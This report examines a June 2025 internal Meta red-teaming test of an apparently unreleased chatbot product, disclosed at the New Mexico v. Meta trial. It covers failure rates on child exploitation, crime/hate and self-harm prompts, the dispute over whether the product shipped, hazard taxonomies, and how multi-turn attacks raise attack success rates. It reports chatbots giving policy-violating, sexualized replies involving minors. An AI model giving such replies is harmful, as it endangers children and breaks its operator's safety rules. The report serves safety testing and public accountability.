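# Failure rates in Meta's internal red-teaming of an unreleased chatbot on child exploitation scenarios

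## What did the February 2026 testimony disclose?

On 16 February 2026, a jury in Santa Fe, New Mexico, heard the results of an internal safety test of one of Meta's chatbot products. According to a company document dated 6 June 2025, the product failed about two-thirds of the test cases on child sexual exploitation.

No public copy of the June 2025 report has turned up. Outsiders know about it only from one expert witness, a few figures shown on a courtroom screen, and the journalists following the trial that day. Meta says it never released the product, while the witness spoke of Meta's chatbots as already available to users.

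### The lawsuit

Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, sued Meta on 5 December 2023, eighteen months before the date on the June 2025 report. His case was about social media. Investigators in his office had set up decoy accounts posing as children of 14 and younger, recorded the sexual solicitations they received, and tracked how Meta responded when told about them, according to North State Journal's *Undercover investigation of Meta heads to first stand-alone trial in New Mexico* (2026). The decoys also received sexually explicit images and posts without having shown any interest in them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn't Guaranteed in New Mexico AG's Trial*.

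The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), a later briefing, summarizes the state's allegations without mentioning chatbots. The state alleged that Meta told the public its platforms were safe for children despite repeated warnings from its own employees and outside experts, and that its recommendation systems steered child accounts toward sexual material and predatory adults. It also alleged that Meta had no effective check on users' ages and built features designed to hold attention, which harmed children's mental health.

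Torrez brought claims under the state's Unfair Practices Act and for public nuisance. The Act is a consumer protection law with penalties of up to $5,000 per violation. A public nuisance is a condition that harms a community at large, and a court can order the responsible party to fix it. Both claims targeted Meta's own conduct because Section 230, a federal law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

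Meta denied the claims and accused the attorney general of cherry-picking documents and making "sensationalist, irrelevant and distracting arguments." It moved the case to federal court. In February 2024, a federal judge sent it back to the state court, which then dropped Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as a defendant but let the claims against the company go ahead, according to Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico v. Meta, Inc. and Mark Zuckerberg* (2024).

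The jury trial ran from 2 February to 24 March 2026 under Judge Bryan Biedscheid and ended in a $375 million penalty against Meta. The judge then heard the nuisance claim without a jury and ruled for the state in August, in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). The jurors had to decide whether Meta had misled consumers about how much harm children faced on its platforms, as Hughes (2026) explained in *Older jurors learn about social media tools during New Mexico Meta trial* for MLex, a news service for lawyers and regulators. For that question, an internal test matters mainly as evidence of what the company knew, and its precision as a measurement matters less.

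### How chatbot records entered the case

Discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents, had ended by August 2025 in the large California proceedings over social media. In New Mexico it was scheduled to stay open until December, and Torrez was still collecting material from Meta while the company was being criticized for how its chatbot dealt with children. He had already linked chatbots to his existing case. Axios' *New Mexico emerges as a hub for kids online safety* (2025) quoted a statement in which he blamed Meta's "lax policies, algorithms, and AI chatbots" for what he described as a marketplace for predators.

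The attorney general's office complained to the court that Meta had refused to produce its internal chatbot records in full. By then, Meta's chatbots had reportedly held sexualized conversations with children and teenagers. Business Insider's *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit* described emails, attached to the state's motions, in which Meta's lawyers called the records irrelevant and said they went beyond an earlier court order. In a filing of 10 October 2025, Meta also argued that producing the records was "entirely infeasible" with two months left for gathering facts and four months until trial.

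Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* reported, citing court documents, that the state won the argument at a hearing on 7 November. It was still unclear which records Meta would have to produce. According to the same story, chatbot evidence was unlikely to appear in the California cases, which were about specific features such as autoplay and infinite scroll.

The state probably obtained the June 2025 report because of that November ruling, since Meta had been arguing that chatbot records were outside the case. This is an inference, and the report may have arrived earlier, because the state's complaint that Meta had not produced the records in full suggests that it had produced some. If the report arrived after the hearing, the state's expert had at most fourteen weeks with it before he testified.

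### The witness

Damon McCoy is a computer scientist at New York University, where he co-directs the Center for Cybersecurity. He also co-founded an online safety research group, now called the Cybersafety Research Center. He had already researched Meta and children in a study of Instagram, written with Laura Edelson, a co-director of the group, and Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who also testified for the state. That study came up during the trial, according to the NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026).

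New Mexico hired McCoy as an expert, which gave him access to the documents Meta had turned over in discovery. On 12 February the court admitted him as an expert in "social media integrity systems." In the industry, "integrity" means keeping abuse, fraud and harmful content off a platform. The field is close to chatbot safety, since both involve writing content policies and checking whether a product follows them, but the label did not explicitly include AI models or how to test them.

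Most of McCoy's reported testimony concerned subjects other than the chatbot. On 13 February he took the jury through internal documents on autoplay, endless scroll and notifications, and said they "demonstrate Meta was aware of some of the harmful outcomes" (Hughes, 2026, *Expert stresses Meta products' addictive nature in New Mexico trial*). He presented the chatbot figures on the next court day, Monday 16 February, again from a Meta document. Because the tests were Meta's, his standing as an expert bears on his opinions about the results but hardly at all on the numbers.

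### Red teaming and the three rates

The June 2025 report gave the results of red teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it produce responses it should not give. Testers usually write messages meant to draw out a forbidden reply, or have another AI model write them, and send each one to the chatbot. A person or a model then checks each answer against the company's content policy and marks any that break it as violating responses. The failure rate for a category is the share of its test cases that count as failures, so a rate of 66.8% would mean 668 failures in every 1,000 cases. Testers choose messages they expect to cause trouble, because the point is to find weaknesses, and the rate describes how the product handled those messages.

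Axios' *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots* is the fullest account of what the jury saw. It quotes the category names and gives one figure for each.

| Category in the June 2025 report | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| "Child sexual exploitation" | 66.8% |
| "Sex related crimes/violent crimes/hate" | 63.6% |
| "Suicide and self harm" | 54.8% |

McCoy told the court, in Axios' paraphrase, that Meta's chatbots violate the company's own content policies almost two thirds of the time. That fits the first two rows but overstates the third, where the product failed in a little over half of the cases. The simple average of the three rates is 61.7%, which would be the overall failure rate only if each category had the same number of cases.

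Along with giving the figures, he said this was "not something that I would want an under-18 user to be exposed to," given how severe some of the conversation types were. He also said that red teaming "should definitely" take place before a company offers such products to the public, especially to minors. Meta replied the same day that it had halted the product's release after the tests showed high failure rates, according to *Meta shares truth about troubled AI chatbot*, a reposted news item.

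### From the courtroom to the news

Axios followed the testimony by video. Courtroom View Network recorded the proceedings in full, and its *State of New Mexico v. META Platforms Inc* (2026) lists a session with plaintiff's witnesses on 16 February. Judge Biedscheid had refused Meta's request to prohibit video coverage, citing the strong presumption of access in New Mexico's rules on courtroom cameras, according to Siegel's *Bellwether Meta social media safety trial begins in New Mexico* on the network's own blog. The three percentages might not have become public if the judge had granted the request.

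Courtroom View Network covers only what happens in front of the jury, so its video does not include any argument the lawyers may have had beforehand about whether jurors should see the June 2025 report or what the tested product was. New Mexico News, a local outlet, also carried a feed and warned viewers that the court might order some evidence or witnesses off the air. The chatbot results evidently stayed on, since Axios says it viewed them on Courtroom View Network.

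Axios published its first version before Meta had responded, and its wording went further than the figures supported. The opening sentence said Meta's chatbots failed to protect minors from sexual exploitation "nearly 70% of the time." According to the same story, the document reports that one product failed 66.8% of test cases. A failed case means the chatbot gave a bad reply in a test, not that Meta failed to protect an actual child. The story now has a different headline, Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026), which reflects Meta's response and refers to a single product instead of "chatbots."

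Copies of the first version kept circulating. NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*, a notice from McCoy's engineering school, keeps the original headline and says that the chatbots violated content policies "up to 67% of the time." The reposted item that carries Meta's reply credits Axios for the percentages. Nearly all the other coverage also credits Axios or just repeats the percentages, so the many reports of the 66.8% figure in effect amount to one source.

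MLex is the exception. *Meta 'shipped' products without proper testing, expert says in New Mexico trial* (Hughes, 2026), published at 00:53 GMT on 17 February, early evening on the 16th in Santa Fe, reported that McCoy told the court Meta had released its chatbot features and its short-video product, Reels, without proper testing, basing this on internal company documents. The story separately confirms that McCoy testified that day about chatbots and testing. It also shows that he was accusing Meta of releasing products too early, which Axios' first version only hints at. The two outlets may still have watched the same video feed, because MLex also followed the trial on Courtroom View Network a week later for *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms* (Hughes, 2026).

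The June 2025 report is hard to trace. It was one of hundreds of documents put before the jurors, who also heard from 40 witnesses, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Jurors begin deliberations in state's trial against Meta*. The August judgment of the New Mexico First Judicial District Court cites other internal Meta papers by exhibit number, such as a May 2020 presentation on teenagers (Plaintiff's Exhibit 00362), but no number or title for the June 2025 report has come to light. The trial transcript is a better place to look. Its pages are numbered continuously across days, and the court cites McCoy's testimony of 13 February at page 2877 and another expert's of 17 February at page 3550. McCoy's account of the chatbot tests should therefore be somewhere in the nearly 700 pages between, probably with the exhibit number beside it.

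## Which product was tested, and was it ever released?

Damon McCoy told the court that the June 2025 report showed "outcomes of the product when it was deployed," according to Benzinga, a financial news outlet. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, contradicted him on X the same day, writing that "after our red teaming efforts revealed concerns, we did not launch this product" and that Meta tests products for exactly this reason. Neither man names the product in any published quotation.

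The meaning of the failure rates depends on whether Meta released the product. If Meta dropped it, the public never received the violating responses, and the test worked as a safety check should. If people were already using it, Meta knew by June 2025 that a product on the market was failing more than half of these test cases. A jury deciding whether Meta had misled consumers would probably judge the company far more harshly in the second case.

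McCoy spoke under oath and had read the document, but as an outsider he could have mistaken a test version for the live product. Meta certainly knows whether it released the product, but Stone was defending the company on social media, where no lawyer could cross-examine him. He also denied launching "this product" without saying what it was, so his denial would be true even if a closely related product was public at the time.

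McCoy's remark that red teaming "should definitely" come before a public release suggests that he believed the product was live. If the document recorded a test before release, Meta had already done what he was recommending. Meta had opened AI Studio, its tool for building chatbots, more than ten months before the date on the report. But McCoy may have been answering a general question about good practice, and the published accounts leave out the lawyers' questions.

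McCoy's complaint that Meta released products without proper testing, which Hughes reported for MLex, offers partial support. The headline of Hughes' story has "shipped" in quotation marks, so the word probably came from the testimony or a Meta document. McCoy evidently accused Meta of releasing some chatbot features too early. But he drew on more than one internal document, and his complaint also included Reels, which a chatbot test could not have covered. His claim about chatbot features may have been based on a different document.

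### How Axios changed its story

After Stone's reply, Axios added to the text of its story as well as changing the headline.

| | First version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the headline | Meta's "AI chatbots" | An "unreleased Meta product" |
| Meta's position | No response yet | Meta did not launch the product |
| McCoy's remark about under-18 users | No product named | Axios says he was referring to Meta AI Studio |
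| McCoy's phrase "when it was deployed" | Absent | Quoted |

In its update, Axios adopted Meta's position in the headline without attributing it to Meta. But it also added two details to the text that favor McCoy's account: his word "deployed" and the link to AI Studio, which the public had been using since July 2024.

Axios made the link to AI Studio when explaining what McCoy meant. His quoted words about keeping under-18 users away from such conversations do not name a product. Axios probably had grounds for the link, since a reporter watching the video would have heard what came just before. But the link applies to his remark about young users and not directly to the percentages, so he could have been giving his opinion of AI Studio after discussing a test of something else. The first version mentioned AI Studio only in a background paragraph at the end, next to a line on Meta's January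 2026 pause of teen access to its AI characters.

Even the first version of the Axios article was inconsistent about what Meta had tested. Axios wrote "chatbots" in the headline and opening sentence but gave each of the three rates for "its product," in the singular. Meta had several chatbots by then, and a result for one would be little evidence about the others.

Readers who find the story elsewhere may still get the earlier reading. The notice from McCoy's engineering school keeps Axios' original headline, and a news aggregator still carried Axios' first version in April 2026, two months after the update. Benzinga led with Meta's denial but wrote that the company had "halted the release," which could describe a launch already under way. Stone said only that Meta did not launch the product.

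### Meta's chatbots in mid-2025

Meta AI is Meta's general assistant for answering questions and helping with everyday tasks. Meta launched it in the United States in September 2023 and released a separate app in April 2025. According to Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, the assistant is also built into Meta's other platforms, and users as young as 13 could talk to it. After its own testing, the nonprofit recommended that nobody under 18 use Meta AI.

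AI characters are chatbots with a persona, such as a fictional figure or a celebrity. Meta treats them as separate from its assistant. In October 2025, it announced controls that would let parents turn off one-on-one chats with AI characters but not turn off the assistant, according to the Associated Press report *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions* (Ortutay, 2025). Outsiders do not always make this distinction. Common Sense Media, for example, assessed "Meta AI" under a headline about "Meta AI companions."

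AI Studio is Meta's tool for making AI characters. Meta began opening it to the US public on 29 July 2024, running on Llama 3.1, Meta's own language model (Meta, 2024). Anyone could build a character on the AI Studio website or in the Instagram app, either from a template or from scratch. Meta suggested harmless characters, such as one that teaches cooking, helps with Instagram captions or makes memes for friends.

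Creators with a following could also use AI Studio to build a chatbot version of themselves. RouteNote, a music distribution company, wrote on its blog that these "Creator AIs" were open to professional accounts, while AI characters were for users who wanted a chatbot based on their own interests. It listed five accounts that already had a Creator AI. Visitors with access would see a message button with a sparkle icon on those accounts.

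The launch date of the AI characters is less clear. A January 2026 news report carried by LexisNexis about a New Mexico filing says that Meta released the chatbots at issue in early 2024, several months before AI Studio opened to the public. The state may have meant earlier characters, or the date may be imprecise. Either way, New Mexico was already arguing about released chatbots before McCoy testified, and he may have understood the June 2025 report to be about them too.

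Teenagers were using these products well before June 2025. In spring 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's AI personas would take part in sexual role-play. One sexualized character was available to users over 13 and stayed up after the newspaper had pointed it out to Meta, according to Storyboard18, a marketing news site. In August 2025, U.S. senators wrote to Meta that its chatbots were widely available on platforms used by more than 60 percent of American teenagers.

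So McCoy's concern about young users applied to products that were already public, whichever one Meta had tested. The Senate letter and the newspaper's findings describe what outsiders found on Meta's platforms, so they can't show which product Meta's internal June 2025 report covered.

### A separate product that Meta dropped

Stone's statement, taken at face value, means that Meta was developing another chatbot product, tested it, and cancelled it after seeing the results. High failure rates would be unsurprising in that case, because developers often test an early version before adding the filters and further training that reduce violating responses.

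Meta's usual response to criticism of its chatbots makes this more believable. When the Journal reported on the AI personas in 2025, a spokesperson did not deny that they were available. According to Storyboard18, the spokesperson called the use the Journal described "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical," and said Meta had taken additional measures. When New Mexico filed documents about the chatbots in January 2026, Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking."

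Meta could have used either defense against the June 2025 report. Red teamers write their messages to provoke bad responses, so "manufactured" would have been an obvious reply. Stone instead made a factual claim about one product, which the state could have contradicted if its own exhibit showed otherwise. A false claim would have been a large risk for a spokesperson during a trial about whether his company had misled the public.

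But if Meta had cancelled a separate product, McCoy was wrong about a basic fact when he said "deployed," and it would be unclear why AI Studio came up in connection with his remarks. Stone could have settled the matter by naming the product but did not, although companies often keep quiet about abandoned products.

The state showed the results to jurors, but that does not establish whether the product was released either. Results from a cancelled product could still help the state's case, because they might show that Meta knew how its chatbot technology could behave. The company could then have had reason to worry about related products that were already public. To make that argument, the state would not have needed to prove that anyone outside Meta had used the tested product.

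### An unreleased version of AI Studio

The characters made with AI Studio depend on the language model Meta uses to run them. In an August 2026 update to AI Studio's launch announcement, Meta said that existing characters and chats would stay active while it upgraded them to its latest model infrastructure. A new model can change how every character replies, even if the character's creator changes nothing, so Meta would have had good reason to red-team a new model before switching AI Studio over to it. In June 2025, Meta could have been testing such a model, or a new feature, and then decided not to release it.

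A few months later, in January 2026, Meta was describing "forthcoming" AI characters with built-in parental controls, trained to stick to subjects such as education, sports and hobbies, according to Communicate Online's *Meta halts AI chatbot interactions for teens amid child safety scrutiny*. Older characters were already public, so "Meta's AI characters" could have meant a released product or an unreleased one that month. The same confusion could have arisen over a test of AI Studio.

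If that is what happened, Stone and McCoy were talking about different versions of the product. Stone was right that Meta never launched the version it had tested. McCoy may have seen AI Studio named in the document, known that the public was using it, and thought the results described the live product. His complaint about chatbot features released without proper testing could also be correct, since it could refer to the features Meta released in 2024.

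The two men may also have been describing different stages. Software developers call a program "deployed" once it is running on a server, even if only employees or a small trial group can use it. RouteNote described the Creator AIs as a test, limited at first to a few accounts and reaching US users over several weeks. There is no direct evidence that Meta gave the 2025 product a small trial of this kind, but if it did and then dropped the product, "deployed" and "did not launch" would both be accurate.

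This explanation fits more of the reported statements than the others do, but it depends heavily on the link Axios made between McCoy's remark and AI Studio. Stone's word "product" is also slightly odd for an update to something already on the market. If Meta did hold back a new version, the old one stayed in use, and its failure rates in June 2025 could have been higher or lower than those shown in court.

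### A product that people were already using

In the reading least favorable to Meta, the company tested chatbots that were already public, and Stone's denial was either false or relied on an unusually narrow meaning of "launch" or "product." McCoy's testimony, taken literally, supports this reading. His complaint about products released without proper testing also fits, because a report from June 2025 would have come long after AI Studio opened.

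Meta would have had a strong reason that spring to examine how its live chatbots handled child sexual exploitation and self-harm. After the Journal's reporting, two US senators, Blackburn and Blumenthal (2025), called on the company to stop deploying chatbots capable of sexual or romantic conversation with minors. They also asked for documents on how Meta had developed and overseen these systems, with a deadline of 13 May. The June 2025 report is dated 24 days after that deadline.

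The timing is equally consistent with a test of an upcoming product. With senators asking questions, Meta would have had good reason to test a new chatbot carefully and cancel it if it showed the same faults.

Stone's denial is the main evidence that the tested product had not been released. The trial ran for another five weeks after he posted it, and the state's lawyers had the document. If the document showed that Meta had released the product, they could have presented the denial to the jury as a new example of the company misleading the public. No report that they did so has turned up, but this is only weak support for the denial because few journalists covered the chatbot evidence.

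No report has appeared of Meta's lawyers questioning McCoy about the word "deployed," though they had an obvious reason to challenge it if they knew the product had never reached the public. They may have challenged it without any journalist writing about it, or they may have preferred not to draw more attention to the percentages. Courtroom View Network's video should include any exchange in front of the jury.

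On balance, a live product is the least likely of these possibilities, because Meta would have had to issue a specific denial that its opponent could easily disprove. Choosing between a separate product and an unreleased version of AI Studio is harder, since Stone's statement fits both and only Axios' remark about AI Studio favors the latter.

### Later filings and statements

After the second phase of the trial, each side filed proposed findings of fact on 12 June 2026, setting out the facts it wanted the judge to adopt. Lawyers normally support each proposed finding with exhibits and testimony, so a passage on the June 2025 report could have named the product. Neither filing could be found for this report.

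*New Mexico AG seeks nearly $1 billion payment from Meta* (Bowling, 2026), a story on the local news site Source NM, covers the filings but does not mention the dispute. Bowling reports that the state's filing ran to nearly 300 pages, and that the state concentrated on depression, eating disorders and suicide risk among young people, blaming features such as infinite scrolling and recommendation algorithms. Meta's lawyers argued that the attorney general was trying to expand public nuisance law. A company spokesperson told Bowling that Meta had introduced 13 safety measures in the past year, but the quoted statement does not mention the chatbot test. A short news story could easily have left out a passage on chatbots from filings this long.

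The New Mexico First Judicial District Court drew on both filings in its August judgment, mostly for age checks, nuisance law and the cost of remedies. Judge Biedscheid did not name a product when he discussed chatbots. He relied there on May testimony from Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, who described how adults and adolescents could misuse Meta's chatbots to create sexualized interactions. He cited McCoy on the addictive design of Meta's platforms, not on chatbots.

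The judge also said that Meta had expressed "exasperated surprise" that people were not using its chatbots as intended. He was therefore writing about chatbots with real users, and his conclusions did not require him to decide whether Meta had ever launched the product in the June 2025 report.

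## What did the three test categories cover?

Only the category names that Axios quoted are public: "Child sexual exploitation," "Sex related crimes/violent crimes/hate" and "Suicide and self harm." These names closely match a published list of categories, with definitions, that Meta had already used in other safety work.

### Where the names probably came from

MLCommons is a nonprofit association of companies and academics that develops standard tests for AI systems. Its AI safety working group created a hazard taxonomy, a fixed list of kinds of harmful content, to sort test prompts and grade replies. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) set out 13 categories and tested seven of them. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, at least three of whom listed Meta as their employer, defined the next version's 12 categories in *AILuminate* (2025).

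Meta also built the list into Llama Guard, its family of models that check users' messages to a chatbot and the chatbot's replies. Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, based their 13 categories on the MLCommons taxonomy. The later Llama Guard 4's categories are also based on it, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*.

The closest link to the June 2025 report is in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the language models that ran AI Studio at its launch. It describes internal sets of adversarial prompts that Meta used to measure how often a model broke the rules, and calls them "heavily inspired by the risk categories from the ML Commons taxonomy." So Meta was sorting similar tests by similar risk categories about a year before the report's date.

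All five harms named in the report are separate categories in the taxonomy. "Sex related crimes" is the most telling name, because most people would write "sex crimes." Meta's instructions for developers, *Llama Guard 3*, use the shorter names "Sex Crimes," "Child Exploitation" and "Self-Harm." The model's description on Microsoft's site, *Llama Guard 3 8B*, has the fuller names, which are nearly identical to the ones shown in court.

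The match is still an inference. "Child sexual exploitation" and "self-harm" are ordinary terms in content moderation, and Meta could have borrowed the names but written its own definitions. The taxonomy also has categories, such as privacy and weapons, that do not appear in coverage of the trial. Their absence is weak evidence against the match, since the state's lawyers had little reason to show the jury results on privacy.

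### What the published definitions include

If Meta followed the taxonomy, the definitions below show roughly what each category covered. Both versions describe replies a chatbot should not give.

| Category | AILuminate | Llama Guard 3 instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | Contains, describes, enables, encourages or endorses sexual abuse of anyone under 18 | Depicts child nudity, or enables, encourages, excuses or depicts sexual abuse of a child |
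| Sex-related crimes | Enables, encourages or endorses crimes such as sexual assault, sex trafficking and harassment | Enables, encourages or excuses crimes such as sexual assault, human trafficking and lewd conduct |
| Violent crimes | Enables, encourages or endorses unlawful violence toward people or animals | Enables, encourages or excuses such violence |
| Hate | Demeans or dehumanizes people because of sensitive personal characteristics | Is hateful toward people because of protected characteristics, or perpetuates negative stereotypes |
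| Suicide and self-harm | Enables, encourages or endorses suicide, self-injury or disordered eating | Enables, encourages or excuses the same acts |

The AILuminate definitions are stricter on child sexual exploitation than on other crimes. A chatbot may describe a murder as long as it does not assist or approve of one. It may give information about child sexual exploitation but may not describe the abuse. A chatbot that treated every subject alike could therefore fail more often in this category than in the others.

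Some harms to children would fall outside the child exploitation category. Both definitions of violent crimes include child abuse, so cases about beating a child would belong in the report's second group. Erotica has its own category in the taxonomy, "Sexual Content," for which no result is public. An explicit conversation with a user who never gave an age might have counted under that category or not at all.

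The suicide and self-harm category also includes eating disorders, but its standard for failure is narrow. A reply that dismissed a suicidal user without offering help would probably pass, because it would neither enable nor encourage suicide.

Fiction makes all of these rules harder to apply. Under the AILuminate guidance, a character in a story may say things that the chatbot could not say in conversation, such as urging another character to go through with a robbery. That exception is easy to apply when a general assistant writes a scene on request. But Meta's AI characters speak as a persona throughout the conversation, so a grader would have trouble deciding where the story stopped.

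The reply to a test case may also break a rule from a different category. Ghosh and colleagues assigned each prompt to one hazard but told the people rating replies to mark any violation, whatever its category. If Meta did the same, the 66.8% would be the share of prompts about child sexual exploitation that drew a violating response of any kind. Most of those responses would presumably concern the same subject as the prompt, though some might not.

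### Three kinds of harm in one percentage

The 63.6% figure is the hardest of the three to interpret because it combines sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate. Readers cannot tell from it whether the product did badly on all of them or very badly on one.

Suppose that two chatbots each face the same 1,000 test cases, 600 of them about hate. The numbers here are invented.

| Kind of harm | Test cases | Failures, chatbot A | Failures, chatbot B |
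|---|---|---|---|
| Sex-related crimes | 200 | 127 (about 64%) | 56 (28%) |
| Violent crimes | 200 | 127 (about 64%) | 40 (20%) |
| Hate | 600 | 382 (about 64%) | 540 (90%) |
| Whole group | 1,000 | 636 (63.6%) | 636 (63.6%) |

Chatbots A and B have the same failure rate for the group, but A's problem is general while B's is mostly with hate, so their developers would need different remedies. A parent worried about sexual violence would much prefer chatbot B.

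The number of cases of each kind also affects a category's failure rate. If the testers had given chatbot B equal numbers of cases on the three harms, and it had failed at the same rate on each harm as before, its rate for the group would have been 46%. The gap of about three points between the report's first two categories therefore doesn't show which subject the product handled worse.

Without the case counts, it is uncertain whether the product had a serious problem with more than one of the harms. If each category had the same number of cases, the three failure rates would average 63.6%. Even if one rate were zero, the other two would have to average 95.4%, so the product would have had a serious problem with at least two of the harms.

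Meta had combined some of these harms before. *R-Judge* (2024), a study of how well language models recognize risks in the behavior of AI agents, lists a single "Violence & Hate" category for the first version of Llama Guard and separate categories for violent crimes, sex-related crimes and hate for Llama Guard 2. The second version performed better in the study, and *R-Judge* tentatively attributes this to the longer list of categories.

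By June 2025, then, Meta had tools that could record the three harms separately. The slashes in the report's label suggest that someone combined existing categories for a summary. If so, the separate results may be elsewhere in the document or in the underlying data.

### Inside the child sexual exploitation category

A single category can also cover different kinds of case. The 2024 version of the taxonomy is hierarchical and divides non-violent crimes, for example, into six subcategories. A test set on child sexual exploitation could likewise contain several kinds of case, and a failure would mean something different in each.

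In some cases, a tester might pose as a child in a conversation that turns sexual. If the chatbot continues the conversation, it could do the same with a real child. Grading these cases depends on the user's age, because the same words sent to an adult might be acceptable or count only as erotica, so the grader has to read the whole exchange. Damon McCoy's remark about keeping under-18 users away from such conversations fits this kind of case best.

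Other testers might write as an adult who wants sexual stories or role-play about children. A failure here means the product would generate sexual material about minors for anyone who asked in the right way. Keeping teenagers off the product would not fix this, because no child takes part in the conversation.

When a user asks for practical help with abuse, a failure could contribute to a crime against a child who has never used the chatbot, so even a low failure rate would be alarming. The quality of the help would also matter, because a vague or useless answer can break the policy without making anyone more dangerous.

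A tester could also try to get the chatbot to agree that abuse is harmless or excusable. Such approval might encourage an offender or persuade a victim that nothing was wrong. Both versions of the definition cover this, one with the word "endorse" and the other with "excuse".

The 66.8% rate could come mainly from any one of these or from a mixture. The first Axios story said that the chatbots failed to protect minors, which assumes that the cases involved young users, but the category's name does not establish that. If most of the cases were requests from adults for sexual fiction, the figure would be weak evidence of how the product treated a 14-year-old.

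Meta tested its competitors' chatbots from a child's point of view at about this time. Hundreds of contractors posed as minors and sent messages about suicide, sex and drugs to ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI, according to The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI*, which summarizes a WIRED investigation. One round in August 2025 used more than 45,000 prompts, many of them written as if by children in crisis. Meta called this responsible, industry-standard safety testing. Since Meta tested its rivals this way in August, it could well have tested its own product the same way by June, and such cases would also have suited the suicide and self-harm category.

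MLCommons wrote its prompts to represent two types of user, each of whom could be either malicious or vulnerable. One asks for harmful content directly, while the other knows a little about how safety rules work and gives a misleading reason for the request. Neither is an expert at defeating safeguards. Meta's red team may have used simpler or much more determined approaches.

### Meta's rules at the time of the test

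McCoy described the failures as violations of Meta's own content policies, so the company's written rules matter at least as much as the taxonomy. In August 2025, two months after the date on the report, Reuters revealed an internal rulebook of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards." It defined which chatbot replies employees and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* carries the Reuters story.

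The standards allowed chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child and to comment on a child's attractiveness, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. At least one example of an acceptable reply involved an eight-year-old. The document said its standards were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable" replies, so they marked the limit of what Meta would accept.

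The rules on the report's second group of harms barred chatbots from using hate speech or encouraging users to break the law. However, an exception let them write statements demeaning people for their protected characteristics, including an argument that one race is less intelligent than another. The standards allowed images of adults being punched or kicked, but not of death or gore. The Reuters story does not cover suicide or self-harm.

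Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them earlier that month, so they were apparently still in the rulebook on 6 June. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies." He said those policies already prohibited sexualizing children and sexualized role-play between adults and minors, but admitted enforcement had been inconsistent.

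His explanation is hard to reconcile with how the document was written and approved. According to the standards, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved them, along with its chief ethicist. Somebody had to write the worked examples in the passages on children, even if that many reviewers could have missed an error in a 200-page document. In his office's *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots*, Senator Markey called the inclusion of the passage on romantic conversations "inexplicable."

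Stone said Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had flagged, and the company declined to comment on the example about race or to provide the updated document.

That autumn, Business Insider obtained a later set of guidelines that contractors used to train and test the chatbots. According to Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots*, the guidelines barred romantic role-play with a minor, role-play in which the chatbot played a minor, and advice to minors about romantic or intimate physical contact. Chatbots could still discuss abuse as a subject. Fox News' *Leaked Meta documents show how AI chatbots handle child exploitation* adds that they could explain in general terms how grooming works and give minors non-sexual advice about social problems.

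The new guidelines also barred content that "enables, encourages, or endorses" child sexual abuse. These are three of the five verbs in the AILuminate definition, in the same order. This supports the idea that Meta consulted the MLCommons taxonomy when writing its chatbot rules, although the guidelines became public months after the June test and may not match what its testers used in the spring.

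The percentages could mean different things depending on which rules were applied. Under the June standards, a chatbot that flirted with a child could pass, so the failures behind the 66.8% would have been replies that went further. Under the autumn guidelines, the flirting itself would have been a violation. The figure for the second group is open to a similar doubt, because a paragraph demeaning a racial group, written at a user's request, meets the taxonomy's definition of hate but was allowed by Meta's own standards.

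## What counted as a failure, and how exact are the percentages?

In the June 2025 report, a failure was most likely a reply that broke Meta's content policy. Damon McCoy described the results that way in court, and Meta's researchers measure their models the same way. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives a "violation rate" for each model and describes red-teaming conversations that end in "a very violating response." Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026 about a new language model for the Meta AI assistant, bases its definition of a violation on the company's content safety policy.

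The failure rate is the number of responses that violated policy divided by the number of test cases. Researchers usually call this an attack success rate, because a failure for the chatbot is a success for the tester. Press accounts often claimed more than the rate measures. Axios initially described a failure to protect minors, and the headline *Meta AI Chatbot Halted After Failing to Block 66.8% of Exploitation Content* treated the figure as the share of harmful material that got past a filter. A response can violate policy without a child or a filter being involved.

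A model's failure rate can vary widely between tests. Muse Spark failed 44.6% of the time when another AI model attacked it over several turns, 20.3% of the time on FORTRESS, an outside benchmark, and 9.0% of the time in a test about misuse for hacking. Those tests covered different subjects, so differences in method explain only part of the spread.

### One message or a whole conversation

A test case can be a single message or a conversation in which the tester responds to the chatbot. Conversations usually produce more failures. In *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025), an AI attacker's success rate rose from 26.1% at the first turn to 60% at the fourth, then leveled off. Human labelers who checked *FERRET* (2026), another automated red-teaming system, put its success rate at 27.4% over 1,000 examples but only 6% on single-message ones. Meta's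 red team also found, while testing Llama 3, that longer conversations mostly led to more harmful replies.

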